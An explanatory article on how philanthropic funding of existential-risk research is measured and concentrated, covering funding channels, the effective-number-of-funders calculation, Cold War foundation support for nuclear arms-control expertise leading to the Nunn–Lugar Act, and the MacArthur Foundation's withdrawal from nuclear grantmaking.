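# Philanthropic funding of existential-risk research and its concentration

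## What counts as existential-risk funding and how its concentration is measured

Existential-risk research is the study of dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and of ways to reduce them. Its subjects include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence that escapes human control, and natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Most of the money has come from private donors, usually very few at a time. How few depends on which dangers and grants one counts, and on whom one credits with a gift that passed through several intermediaries.

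### Which risks belong to the field

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a collapse that people survive but from which civilisation never recovers. Global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a broader term for any risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity would recover.

Definitions of existential risk and global catastrophic risk (GCR) vary. The US Congress wrote both terms into law in 2022, and the text on govinfo, *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines existential risk only as the potential for human extinction. For a global catastrophe, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković set a threshold of roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, as Baum (2009) noted in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*. World War II exceeded that threshold several times over. *Global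 Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a short study by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), uses the term much more strictly, covering only risks that could change humanity's very long-term course for the worse. Preparing for a pandemic on the scale of 1918 counts as GCR work by the death threshold, but arguably not by Open Philanthropy's definition, since the world recovered from 1918.

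Philosophers disagree over the details of how to define existential catastrophe. One question in Greaves (2023), *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, is whether the definition should be based on lost potential or lost expected value. Funders' databases do not record such distinctions. They sort grants by cause, such as AI or biosecurity, so in practice the disagreement is over which causes to include.

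### What the money buys

University centres employ academics to study the risks. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge is one, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, now closed, was another. Independent institutes, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, do research outside the universities. Some of them have grown large. FAR.AI, which works on the safety of advanced AI, announced that it had secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Policy groups, such as the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, try to bring the risks to the attention of governments and international bodies.

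Fellowships and training also receive a share of the funding. Campos and Schiff explain in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the first people to work on extreme risks from AI had no curriculum, university programme or recognised credential, so donors had to pay to build the field as well as for its research. Donors funded online courses, conferences, internships, discussion forums and programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for six months.

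Grants differ enormously in size. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a small grantmaking platform, lists 1,276 grants by the training organisation BlueDot Impact totalling $9.15 million, and one Coefficient Giving grant of $160 million. Counting grants would give a very misleading picture of the field, so concentration measures use dollars.

Many of the donors belong to or are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find, by evidence and argument, where money and work do the most good. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011, and Campos and Schiff trace the movement to three interests: how to reason better, how to give more efficiently, and how to secure civilisation's long-run future. Its followers judge a grant by its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If ten teams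 are already pursuing a question, paying for an eleventh may achieve little. The movement also supports global health and animal welfare, so a tally of "effective altruist funding" includes a lot of money unrelated to existential risk and leaves out donors who fund existential-risk work for other reasons.

### How a gift reaches its recipient

A donor can simply pay the organisation. Outsiders may never learn of a direct gift unless one of the two parties announces it.

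Private foundations, which are charities that usually draw their money from one person, family or company, are easier to follow. In the United States, each must file a yearly tax return, the Form 990-PF, listing every grant it made that year, as the Hewlett Foundation explains. Most must also distribute at least 5 per cent a year of the assets they do not use directly for charity. The median payout for tax year 2022 was 5.71 per cent, according to the IRS, the US tax authority, so the typical foundation paid out little more than the required minimum.

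A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity called the sponsoring organisation. The donor gets the tax benefit immediately, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *IRS, Treasury Release Proposed Regulations on Donor-Advised Funds*, and recommends grants from the account later. The sponsor legally owns the money, and the donor keeps only what the IRS calls "advisory privileges". In practice, these privileges give the donor considerable influence. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving tells recipients in its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* that more than 99 per cent of the grants it recommends receive final approval.

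The same document shows how one decision-maker can appear under several names. Coefficient Giving typically recommends a grant to a donor-advised fund at one of two sponsors, to the Good Ventures Foundation, or to an affiliated action fund, which then pays the recipient. The recipient's bank statement shows the name of the payer. To count as a public charity for tax purposes, an American charity generally has to show broad public support. Grants from Coefficient Giving's donor-advised funds count towards that test, but grants from the Good Ventures Foundation do not, even if the same staff chose both. A charity can therefore pass the test while depending almost entirely on one source.

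Pooled funds combine money from several donors and leave the choice of grants to a common staff or committee. One example is the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropies started in late 2023 and which has more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. In regranting, a donor gives budgets to other people, called regrantors, who make grants at their own discretion. On Manifund's platform, regrantors act independently, and a grant can go through in days. Regranting spreads the decisions among more people, but the money still comes from the same donor, and every regrantor's budget ends if that donor stops giving.

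Recipients care about the terms of a grant as much as the amount. Restricted money pays for a stated project, while unrestricted money, or general support, pays for whatever the organisation thinks best, including rent, reserves or a change of direction. Coefficient Giving requires recipients of restricted grants to return money unspent by the end date or ask for an extension, and to raise significant changes in activities with the programme officer. It also limits overheads to 10 per cent of direct costs at universities and typically 15 per cent elsewhere. Two institutes with equal incomes can therefore differ greatly in how much a funder steers them and how long they would last if that funder left.

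### Why totals disagree

*Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, updated a 2022 tally of the movement's grants and got different numbers for the same funders. Jacco attributes the differences to adjusting for inflation, using a different source for one large grantmaker, removing duplicate gifts differently, and keeping grants labelled "other". The first version of the post showed funding declining steadily since 2022, but Jacco withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied figures for more funders and for grants that Open Philanthropy had not yet published.

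Funding totals depend partly on when money is counted. A commitment is money that a funder has promised to a grantee, often over several years, so commitments can far exceed payments. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, had by late September 2026 announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes, approved agreements for over $750 million, and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press reporting that Manifund cites. Any of these figures could reasonably be reported as what the foundation has given. Multi-year grants also distort annual comparisons. Coefficient Giving made BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, which adds $25.6 million to that year's funding if counted in full, or about $8.5 million if divided equally over the three years.

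BlueDot also illustrates double counting, because it makes grants itself. If Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot and BlueDot passes the money on to a young researcher, a list of grants can count that money once under each grantmaker. Manifund warns that its own summary may count some money twice in this way. Advised gifts can create the same problem. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* explains that outside donors who take its recommendations can pay the grantees themselves or have Coefficient Giving handle the payment. Either way, the adviser and the donor could each report the gift as their own.

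Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* explains that it withheld a few grants because some grantees live under governments that target charity workers, some work on contentious political issues where publicity would help their opponents, and some ask for privacy. Most grants are published, typically within a few months, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, but the delay alone can leave large gaps. One reader of Jacco's tally noted signs that the public database then lacked as much as half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Manifund found that the $160 million grant Coefficient Giving announced in July 2026 was still missing from the database that autumn. Because outsiders rely most on the biggest funder's records, these gaps tend to make the field look less concentrated than it is.

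The largest differences between estimates probably come from how they define the field. Open Philanthropy's 2014 study counted only groups that addressed global catastrophic risks as a whole, excluding those that work on a single danger, and found a few small organisations with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. The Skoll Global Threats Fund, which the same study mentions, had by itself made about $10 million in grants in 2011, mostly on climate change, with some support for work on nuclear weapons and pandemics. If all nuclear policy or all pandemic preparedness is included, the specialist institutes account for only a small share of the total. Counting only work done with extinction in mind would exclude arms-control experts who may have done more to prevent a nuclear war than anyone who describes their work as "existential".

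It is also unclear which AI research counts as existential-risk work. Campos and Schiff separate research on extreme risks from AI ethics, which covers issues such as bias, privacy and discrimination, but they acknowledge that the two overlap and that the division misdescribes many people. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* would widen the field, arguing that catastrophe may arise from a combination of ordinary social weaknesses, none of which looks like a global risk by itself. Even with an agreed boundary, researchers still have to classify each grant. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns each of 89 organisations to one or two causes based on its website, and reports a minimum figure for each cause because so many of the organisations do several kinds of work.

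### Top-funder share and the effective number of funders

A funder's share is its giving divided by the field's total, and the top-funder share is the largest of these. It measures how much of the field's income would disappear if the biggest funder left and nobody stepped in, but it doesn't show how the rest is divided among the other funders.

The sum of squared shares includes every funder but gives large shares far more weight than small ones. Economists call it the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure market concentration. It is the chance that two dollars picked at random from the field's income came from the same funder. With a single funder, it equals 1. If N funders give equally, it equals N × (1/N)², or 1/N, so dividing 1 by the sum gives N. When shares are unequal, the same division gives the effective number of funders, which is the number of equal givers that would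 produce the same concentration.

If three funders give $70 million, $20 million and $10 million to a hypothetical field, their shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The squares of those shares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.54, and 1 ÷ 0.54 is about 1.85. The field is therefore slightly more concentrated than one with two equal funders, for which the same calculation gives 2.

The accounting choices described above can change the answer a great deal, as variations on the same invented field show.

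| Change to the count | Amounts ($ million) | Top-funder share | Sum of squared shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70, 20, 10 | 70% | 0.54 | 1.85 |
| The $20 million funder is a pool, and half its money came from the largest donor | 80, 10, 10 | 80% | 0.66 | 1.52 |
| The largest funder keeps $20 million of its grants secret | 50, 20, 10 | 62.5% | 0.47 | 2.13 |
| $60 million of the largest funder's money is a three-year promise, and only the first third counts | 30, 20, 10 | 50% | 0.39 | 2.57 |
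| A wider definition of the field adds ten funders who give $10 million each | 70, 20, 10 and ten of 10 | 35% | 0.16 | 6.25 |

Small donors have little effect on the effective number. If one funder gives 70 per cent, the figure is 1.72 when a single other funder gives the rest, and only about 2.04 when a thousand people give the rest in equal shares. That seems about right for measuring how much the field depends on its largest funder, though some would call it a defect because a thousand small donors are unlikely all to quit in the same year.

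Funders are often not independent of one another, and neither measure accounts for this. Two donors count as two even if they follow the same adviser's recommendations, or if their fortunes are in the same company's shares and one crash could ruin both. Both measures also describe a whole field, so they can hide an individual organisation's dependence on one funder. A field with five equal funders has an effective number of five even if each funder pays the entire budget of a different institute.

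## Foundations that paid for nuclear arms-control expertise during the Cold War

Nuclear war was the first danger to humanity's survival to attract steady private funding, decades before existential-risk research had a name. From the early 1970s, a few American foundations paid to train and employ civilian experts on nuclear weapons who were free to disagree with the U.S. government.

Government funding preceded foundation funding. *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States* (Evangelista, 2025) describes how, into the 1960s, the CIA secretly paid for university research, and how the RAND Corporation, a think tank that began as a project of the US Army Air Forces, drew academics into work on strategy. Evangelista is a Cornell political scientist whose own programme later took money from several of the foundations. From 1957, the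 Pugwash conferences also gave scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain an informal way to discuss disarmament (Karnofsky, 2019, *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*). Paul Doty and Ruth Adams, who attended the first conference, later shaped the foundations' programmes.

### Ford's university centres

The Ford Foundation paid for an arms-control study group of Harvard and MIT professors in the early 1960s. In March 1973 its board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security and arms control. Harvard received $3 million of this and used it to open the Center for Science and International Affairs, now the Belfer Center. Cornell received $400,000 over five years. MIT, Stanford and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva also received grants around that time.

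McGeorge Bundy, the Ford Foundation's president from 1966 to 1979, had a large influence on the decision. He had been a dean at Harvard and then President Kennedy's national security adviser. Bundy and Doty, a Harvard chemist who had advised the Eisenhower administration on disarmament, worried that the arms-control experts of the Second World War generation would leave no successors. According to local legend at Harvard, the two sketched the plan on a napkin over a pitcher of martinis in Aspen. Steven Miller, a long-time member of the Harvard centre, told Evangelista that the story might be true. By Miller's account, Ford certainly made the grants on its own initiative, and Bundy avoided the foundation's normal procedures.

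Ford paid mostly for people's time. Harvard supported 11 graduate and postdoctoral fellows in the first year and 21 research fellows in the second, and more than 400 passed through the centre over the next 25 years. Ford also funded the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a series of meetings between scientists from the two countries. Evangelista credits these meetings with helping to develop some arms-control initiatives. In 1978 Ford offered Harvard and Cornell endowments, hoping that the centres would outlast its interest in them.

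### New funders in the 1980s

Relations between Washington and Moscow worsened around 1980, and more donors entered the field. In 1982, the psychiatrist David Hamburg became president of the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation created by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie. The next year he launched a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War, which supported arms-control research, American institutions that studied the subject, and joint work with Soviet scholars. The foundation's *Doomsday Diverted* (2015) puts its spending on US–Soviet relations and related dangers in the 1980s and 1990s at about $120 million. By a separate count, the foundation has awarded over 620 grants worth about $180 million to reduce nuclear dangers since 1983.

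The Chicago-based John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation set up its peace and security programme in 1984. Jerome Wiesner, a board member and former White House science adviser, pushed for it and recruited Adams, the longtime editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as its first director. Over seven years Adams helped distribute $133 million among 655 recipients, an average of about $200,000 each, whereas Ford made a few large grants.

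Wiesner wanted newcomers who would ask established scholars "rude questions", according to Benedict, Platz and Schlater in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*. MacArthur therefore funded fellowships at major universities, scholars elsewhere through the Social Science Research Council, and individual projects by journalists, activists and independent analysts. For example, the MacArthur Foundation's *University of Maryland, College Park* lists grants awarded between 1984 and 1987 of $800,000 for fellowships and related research, $400,000 for a multinational history of the nuclear age, and $300,000 for graduate students and collaboration between disciplines.

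Some grants paid for work that governments were reluctant to do. In the late 1980s, the MacArthur Foundation paid for American scientists and environmentalists to board a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles and take joint measurements. According to the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, John Holdren, then on its board, doubted that anyone else would have funded the trip. MacArthur, Carnegie and the smaller W. Alton Jones Foundation also funded experiments by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, on how to verify compliance with arms-control agreements.

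Foundations also funded activists. Ford, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Rockefeller Family Fund together spent about $7 million on anti-nuclear groups between 1974 and 1982, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Give Peace a Grant*. In 1981 a board member of the American Civil Liberties Union in San Francisco started the Ploughshares Fund, which made nuclear danger its central concern. The arms-control analyst Krepon, whose own career depended on such grants, names Ploughshares, MacArthur and Carnegie as the field's three big backers in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*.

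The field was less diverse than its list of funders suggests, because they often supported the same people. The National Security Archive's *Foundation Support* lists nine foundations in the acknowledgements for one book, *Israel and the Bomb*, including Carnegie, MacArthur, W. Alton Jones, Ploughshares and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. Staff also moved between funders. Jane Wales, who helped Hamburg run Carnegie's nuclear work, headed the international programmes of Carnegie and W. Alton Jones at different times. A researcher turned down by one foundation could apply to another, but might well meet the same assumptions there.

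### From research grants to the Nunn–Lugar Act

In 1991 the Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and was collapsing. The Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act, usually called Nunn–Lugar after the Democratic senator Sam Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar, committed the United States to helping secure and destroy them. Foundations often cite the Act as their greatest success in the field. The historian Benjamin Soskis examined that claim in *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), using foundation reports, scholarly histories and participants' recollections. He shows that the relevant grants began years before the crisis.

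MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between December 1984 and December 1989. The last was worth $5 million over five years. John Steinbruner and colleagues at Brookings used money from MacArthur, Carnegie and W. Alton Jones to develop the idea of cooperative security. Ashton Carter at Harvard and William Perry at Stanford also worked on it. They argued that rival states could make themselves safer by restraining their forces and opening their arsenals to one another, instead of relying on threats alone. Carter directed a Harvard centre that had opened in 1973 with Ford money, so Ford's grant also had some part in this work nearly twenty years later.

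Carnegie and MacArthur also funded a Prevention of Proliferation Task Force. Carter's Harvard team wrote the task force's 1991 report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, which explained how control over Soviet warheads could break down if republics seceded or civil order collapsed, and recommended an American assistance programme.

Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, had been coming to a similar view. He visited Moscow shortly after the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 and left convinced that Washington had to help keep the Soviet nuclear arsenal under central control. With Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, Nunn proposed a package of humanitarian aid and help dismantling weapons. The White House gave it little support, opponents attacked it as foreign aid, and he and Aspin withdrew it on 13 November.

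Six days later Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to a meeting with Nunn and Lugar. Carter and Perry had often met both senators at Carnegie's events. Carter summarised the Harvard study, then stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft a bill. On 21 November he repeated the briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators of both parties. The Senate approved $500 million of Pentagon money by 86 votes to 8 on 25 or 28 November (accounts differ), and President Bush signed the Act on 12 December. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen Senate opinion change so abruptly.

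After the vote, Carnegie subsidised a March 1992 trip to Russia and Ukraine for Hamburg, Carter, Perry and four senators, including Nunn and Lugar. After the trip, Nunn and Lugar won authority for the programme to convert defence industries, clean up military sites and house displaced officers of the Soviet missile forces. Perry later became Secretary of Defense, and Carter took charge of the programme as an assistant secretary. By Lugar's count, the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 32 nuclear submarines by December 2009.

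### How much of the credit belongs to the grants

Congress would not accept the first bill, but it passed many of the same provisions within about two weeks, after Carter's briefings. This looks a little like a natural experiment on the effect of the briefings, but two other things also changed. Lugar's sponsorship gave the second bill support from both parties, and its backers concentrated on nuclear dangers, which made it easier to defend as spending on American security.

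Soviet officials were lobbying too. In late October Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister of atomic energy, told a group of senators that his country lacked the facilities and money to store and dismantle its weapons, and asked for help. Three other Soviet visitors brought similar warnings by mid-November. Sara Kutchesfahani, a political scientist whose dissertation Soskis uses heavily, gives these visitors most of the credit for conveying the urgency, and Lugar suggested much the same in 1999. But most of this lobbying took place before the first bill failed, so the warnings were evidently not enough by themselves.

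Foundations may also deserve some credit for the Soviet lobbying. Two of the visitors, Sergey Rogov and Andrey Kokoshin, worked at Moscow's USA-Canada Institute. Wales's *Advancing Stability in an Era of Change* lists that institute as a member of a research consortium on cooperative security that Carnegie supported. By 1991 Carnegie had funded conversations between American and Soviet experts for most of a decade.

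Nunn's earlier efforts are a bigger problem for the foundations' claim. He had tried to pass a similar law before hearing Carter's briefing, and the senators' aides were already working on a new scheme when Carter arrived. A former member of the Harvard team recalled that Carter had not gone to the meeting to pitch a particular programme. Soskis thinks that Nunn might have passed something similar without the report, but almost certainly not as quickly. The Soviet Union was weeks from dissolution, so a few months' delay could have mattered a great deal. Soskis could not establish how much of the report's content went into the Act, or whether the researchers could have done the work with their universities' money.

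The cost is just as uncertain. Benedict (2004), then the director of MacArthur's programme, compared about $2 million of philanthropy with a government programme of nearly $8 billion and called it "not a bad return". The $2 million cannot cover everything that made the Act possible. MacArthur's last grant to Brookings alone was $5 million, although it also paid for other work. Hamburg could gather the right people within days because Carnegie had spent years introducing them to one another. A fair estimate would include the cost of those years and of grants for other ideas that never found a sponsor. The total would probably be tens of millions of dollars, which would still be cheap if it brought the Act forward by even a few months.

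Nearly all the witnesses to the foundations' influence had an interest in how it was judged, and some of their recollections are unreliable. The interview with Benedict that MacArthur published dates the crucial conversations with Nunn and Lugar to "around 1992", after the Nunn-Lugar Act had passed. It also credits the programme with deactivating over 28,000 strategic warheads in Russia, nearly four times Lugar's figure. *The Gift of Giving* (2012) argues that almost every big success in arms control began with grant-supported work, but warns that the essay itself is "ridden with conflicts of interest". There is little independent evidence. Onderco (2025), in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, calls the evidence for foundations' success in spreading their ideas "often fragmentary" and finds very few comprehensive evaluations of their grants.

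According to a case study that Soskis quotes, from a casebook by the philanthropy scholar Joel Fleishman, drawing a "straight line" from the grants to the Act would be "a gross oversimplification". The evidence supports the narrower claim that foundations gave Nunn and Lugar a detailed analysis and a credible expert when they needed both, and that this probably helped the law pass sooner and work better.

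### Did foundation money tame the debate?

Senators listened to Carter because they trusted people like him. Critics see this closeness to government as the main fault of foundation-funded expertise. Evangelista calls arms control a "conservative alternative to nuclear disarmament". The agreements of the 1970s regulated the arms race without ending it, and each side accumulated tens of thousands of weapons during the talks. In the critics' view, the foundations paid for a profession that managed nuclear arsenals and left little room for people who wanted to abolish them.

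Ford's record lends the charge some support. As Kennedy's adviser, Bundy had opposed informal contacts with Soviet scientists when the maverick physicist Leo Szilard proposed them. At Ford, he funded such contacts once scientists with better establishment credentials ran them. Harvard, which produced a future Secretary of Defense, received more than seven times as much as Cornell. Cornell's programme was the only one with "peace" in its name, and its faculty were better known as critics of the arms race. Philanthropically funded academic work also helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, according to notes from Open Philanthropy (2014). Examples of direct pressure on grantees are harder to find. The clearest is from 2015, when MacArthur's staff told two applicants to change their subject from nuclear disarmament to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers".

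Research on other funders offers only indirect support. *No such thing as a free donation?* notes that many scholars see widespread self-censorship and conformism in nuclear policy analysis, and investigates whether funding is partly to blame. However, the donors it examines are defence contractors and governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. Foundation grants may well have let analysts avoid depending on either.

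Defenders of the foundations can point to substantial funding for dissent. MacArthur supported Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, and leaders of the Nuclear Freeze movement, which campaigned to halt the arms race. The foundation also gave $1.2 million between 1986 and 1993 to a Washington group. MacArthur Foundation's *Center for National Security Studies* records that the group's work included legal assistance and research on government secrecy and nuclear war. The John Merck Fund's *Disarmament Grantmaking* describes support for "alternative defense", the idea of cutting arsenals to what a country needs to defend itself, and, from 1988, for campaigners who wanted all nuclear states to reduce their stockpiles.

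Some grantees directly opposed government policy. Cornell physicists, several of whom had MacArthur support, helped organise a boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for defences against nuclear missiles. By 1987 more than half of the physicists in the top 20 American departments had pledged not to work on it. Some conservatives objected to the funders' politics. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Making Philanthropy Safe for the World* accused the leading security foundations of funding an "ambitious and highly politicized agenda" built around arms control and international law.

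The criticism therefore fits Ford's centres in the 1970s better than the wider field of the 1980s. Funding dissent does not fully answer it, because a foundation can support protesters and still give fellowships, professorships and introductions to senators mainly to people who accept deterrence. Settling the question would require a breakdown of grants by what recipients argued for, and nobody appears to have made one. Funders also faced a trade-off, because a group that demanded the abolition of nuclear weapons would have been less likely to get Carter's meeting with Nunn and Lugar. That meeting produced the Act that led to the destruction of thousands of nuclear weapons.

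### The money after 1991

Private support for university research on security fell sharply after the Cold War ended. Evangelista writes that Ford moved towards education and social justice at home, although Benedict recorded an increase in its peace and security grants in the mid-1990s. Pasic found in *Foundations in Security* that foundations were broadening "security" to include environmental damage, migration and disease. Older security topics had to compete with these new ones, and the broader definition makes it hard to say how much of the lost money had gone to other dangers.

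Cornell's endowment shows that a departing funder could do little to protect a program. The Ford Foundation gave $500,000 in 1978 and required the university to add $250,000, plus a yearly contribution from its own budget that would start at no less than $30,000 and rise over time. According to Evangelista, Cornell never made the yearly payments. In 1983 a vice president drafted a memo conceding that the university might be "delinquent" on a related promise to raise more endowment, but later appeals to administrators failed, and Ford did not enforce the agreement. Harvard's centre fared better because the Belfer family endowed it again in 1997.

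A larger loss came in 2000, when W. Alton Jones stopped funding peace and security groups. Benedict estimated that it had been giving $10–12 million of the about $40 million the field received each year, or 25 to 30 per cent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a new organisation with a large budget, spent much of its money on securing weapons material and gave less to the work of existing policy groups than they had hoped. Share prices then fell, and the remaining foundations could not make up the difference. The field depended more on Carnegie, Ploughshares and MacArthur, until MacArthur announced in late 2020 that it would leave as well.

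## The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear funding

The MacArthur Foundation took about three years to leave nuclear funding. According to *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, an account by two of its programme officers, Kalionzes and Schlater, the foundation decided at the end of 2020 to stop, told grantees in February 2021, chose its last grants in June 2022 and scheduled the final payments for the end of 2023. It had given $460 million for nuclear security over three decades before it began its last nuclear programme.

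### A bet with a deadline

Julia Stasch became MacArthur's president in 2014 and inherited 18 programmes. She began closing most of them and put much of the money into four "big bets", large programmes with end dates and measurable goals, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*. The programmes covered climate change, criminal justice, Nigeria and nuclear weapons. The nuclear programme received the least, $130.2 million including the final grants, compared with $458.7 million for climate.

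MacArthur's nuclear bet focused on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, since a bomb needs one or the other. Countries had cut their arsenals from 70,000 warheads at the height of the Cold War to nearly 16,000 in 2015, but they still held enough of these materials for tens of thousands more, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. MacArthur wanted governments to agree by 2030 to stop producing the materials and eliminate their stockpiles. By 2025, it hoped to see a stronger "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, agreements and norms that restrain the spread and use of nuclear technology.

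The strategy was badly timed. MacArthur's board endorsed it in December 2015, when a series of international summits had persuaded many countries to reduce or give up their nuclear material. Donald Trump won the presidency within a year, and his administration later left the Iran nuclear deal, the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. In 2017 the board approved more spending on protecting existing agreements, and MacArthur dropped some other work, including grants on security between India and Pakistan, but kept the same goals and deadlines.

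MacArthur had also hired ORS Impact, a Seattle consultancy, to judge whether its nuclear strategy was working. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) examined the strategy, under which MacArthur had by then made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations. The evaluation drew on interviews, surveys, grant reports and an analysis of debate in Congress.

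The consultants found small successes. Grantees had kept unofficial talks between rival countries going and had contributed to several national decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina and American research into powering submarines with fuel unsuitable for bombs. But a proposed treaty to end production of weapons material had stalled, and the nuclear regime was considerably weaker than in 2015. The consultants saw no "clear line of sight" from the grants to the goals for 2025 or 2030.

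Gienapp and colleagues were less sure why. The political climate was hostile, but they also suspected gaps in MacArthur's reasoning about how policy papers and informal talks would lead to a global agreement. Their verdict on the 2025 goal would hold unless politics improved and MacArthur changed its strategy and grants.

### Why MacArthur left

MacArthur's official explanation follows the evaluation closely. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the programme in its last years, wrote that they could not see a way to reach its ambitious goals in the time allowed. John Palfrey, who succeeded Stasch in 2019, gave a more general reason. He told Inside Philanthropy that a foundation must end programmes to change with the times and support a wider range of grantees.

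Neither reason fully explains the decision. All the big bets had end dates, but the MacArthur Foundation acknowledges in a footnote to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) that this one finished earlier than planned. The evaluation is also a weak reason to leave the whole field, because it tested one strategy against one set of goals. The foundation warns that applying the findings to the wider field, or to grantees' work in general, "is a misuse of this report". The consultants had even listed opportunities for further work, including Japan's surplus plutonium and the risks of new reactor designs.

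Grantees noticed a gap in the board's reasoning. In the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, its director, Daryl Kimball, called it "puzzling" that the board had not moved the money to nuclear work with better prospects. He also thought the original timetable was unrealistic, because experts had been trying to end production of weapons material since the 1960s.

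Others think the real cause was a change of priorities among the foundation's leaders. Christian Ruhl, who makes nuclear grants at the charity Founders Pledge, commented on *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap* (Todd, 2024) that, as he understood it, internal politics and shifting priorities had ultimately driven the withdrawal, rather than the programme's impact. Krepon wrote that the new leadership felt it had to choose between arms control and other causes, and that it preferred homelessness.

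Both men were judging from outside the foundation, but the changes in personnel fit their account. Stasch, who had launched the bet, left in 2019. Emma Belcher, who had led MacArthur's nuclear work, left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund. The two people with most reason to defend nuclear grantmaking had therefore gone by the time the strategy came up for review late that year. The official and unofficial explanations are compatible, since the evaluation gives a good reason to end the big bet, and a loss of interest among the leadership would explain why MacArthur did not replace it with another nuclear programme.

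### How much money the field lost

MacArthur estimated that it supplied about 45 per cent of philanthropic funding for civil-society groups working on nuclear issues, mainly in the United States. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put the coming shortfall at only about $5 million a year, roughly 11 per cent of the $47 million private donors were giving. Alexandra Toma ran the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors that keeps a database of grants in the field.

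The 45 per cent is MacArthur's share before any replacement, whereas the $5 million is the annual gap that would remain after a new donor arrived. Toma calculated that MacArthur had given about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, and subtracted the $10 million a year that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and is close to effective altruism, expected to give through a new nuclear programme.

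Even without that subtraction, Toma's figures put MacArthur's share at 32 per cent. Part of the remaining difference comes from differing figures for MacArthur's grants. The foundation told Inside Philanthropy in 2022 that it gave around $20 million a year, and using that figure instead of Toma's $15 million raises the total to $52 million and MacArthur's share to 38 per cent. MacArthur also counted only money for civil-society groups, and this narrower definition of the field probably explains the rest.

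Toma's estimate was out of date within months. According to Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the $10 million was going to come from the FTX Future Fund, a new grantmaker funded by a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange collapsed in November 2022. Longview had already hired two grantmakers, who had about $500,000 to distribute in 2023. Substituting that figure for the expected $10 million in Toma's calculation gives a gap of $14.5 million a year, nearly three times the original estimate. MacArthur's last payments offset part of the loss in 2023, so the full loss came a year later. Todd estimated that total annual philanthropy in the field fell by $20 million, from $50 million to $30 million.

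One of Todd's readers, Vasco Grilo, objected that philanthropy is a tiny part of what the world spends on preventing nuclear war. He estimated that losing all of it would cut the total, which includes government spending, by only about 1 per cent. Todd replied that some work depends on private money, including lobbying and policy ideas that should not come from any one government. That seems right for most of what MacArthur funded, because a defence ministry has little reason to pay people to argue that its nuclear strategy is mistaken.

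Losses also varied widely between organisations. Toma found that MacArthur was a major backer of some of the field's biggest institutions and also supported several groups with few other large funders. A cut that a big institution could absorb might close one of the smaller groups.

### The capstone grants

MacArthur spent a further $30 million as it left the field, in a final phase it called a capstone. According to Chang and colleagues, its aim shifted from achieving particular policy results to leaving behind a more varied and inventive field. ORS Impact evaluated this programme too. Between December 2022 and July 2024 it conducted 62 interviews, about half with grantees and half with outside experts and other funders. It rated four groups of grants on a scale of no, "some", "mixed" and "good" progress.

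| Purpose of the grants | Amount ($ million) | Grantees | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | 5.5 | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | 4.3 | 5 | Some |
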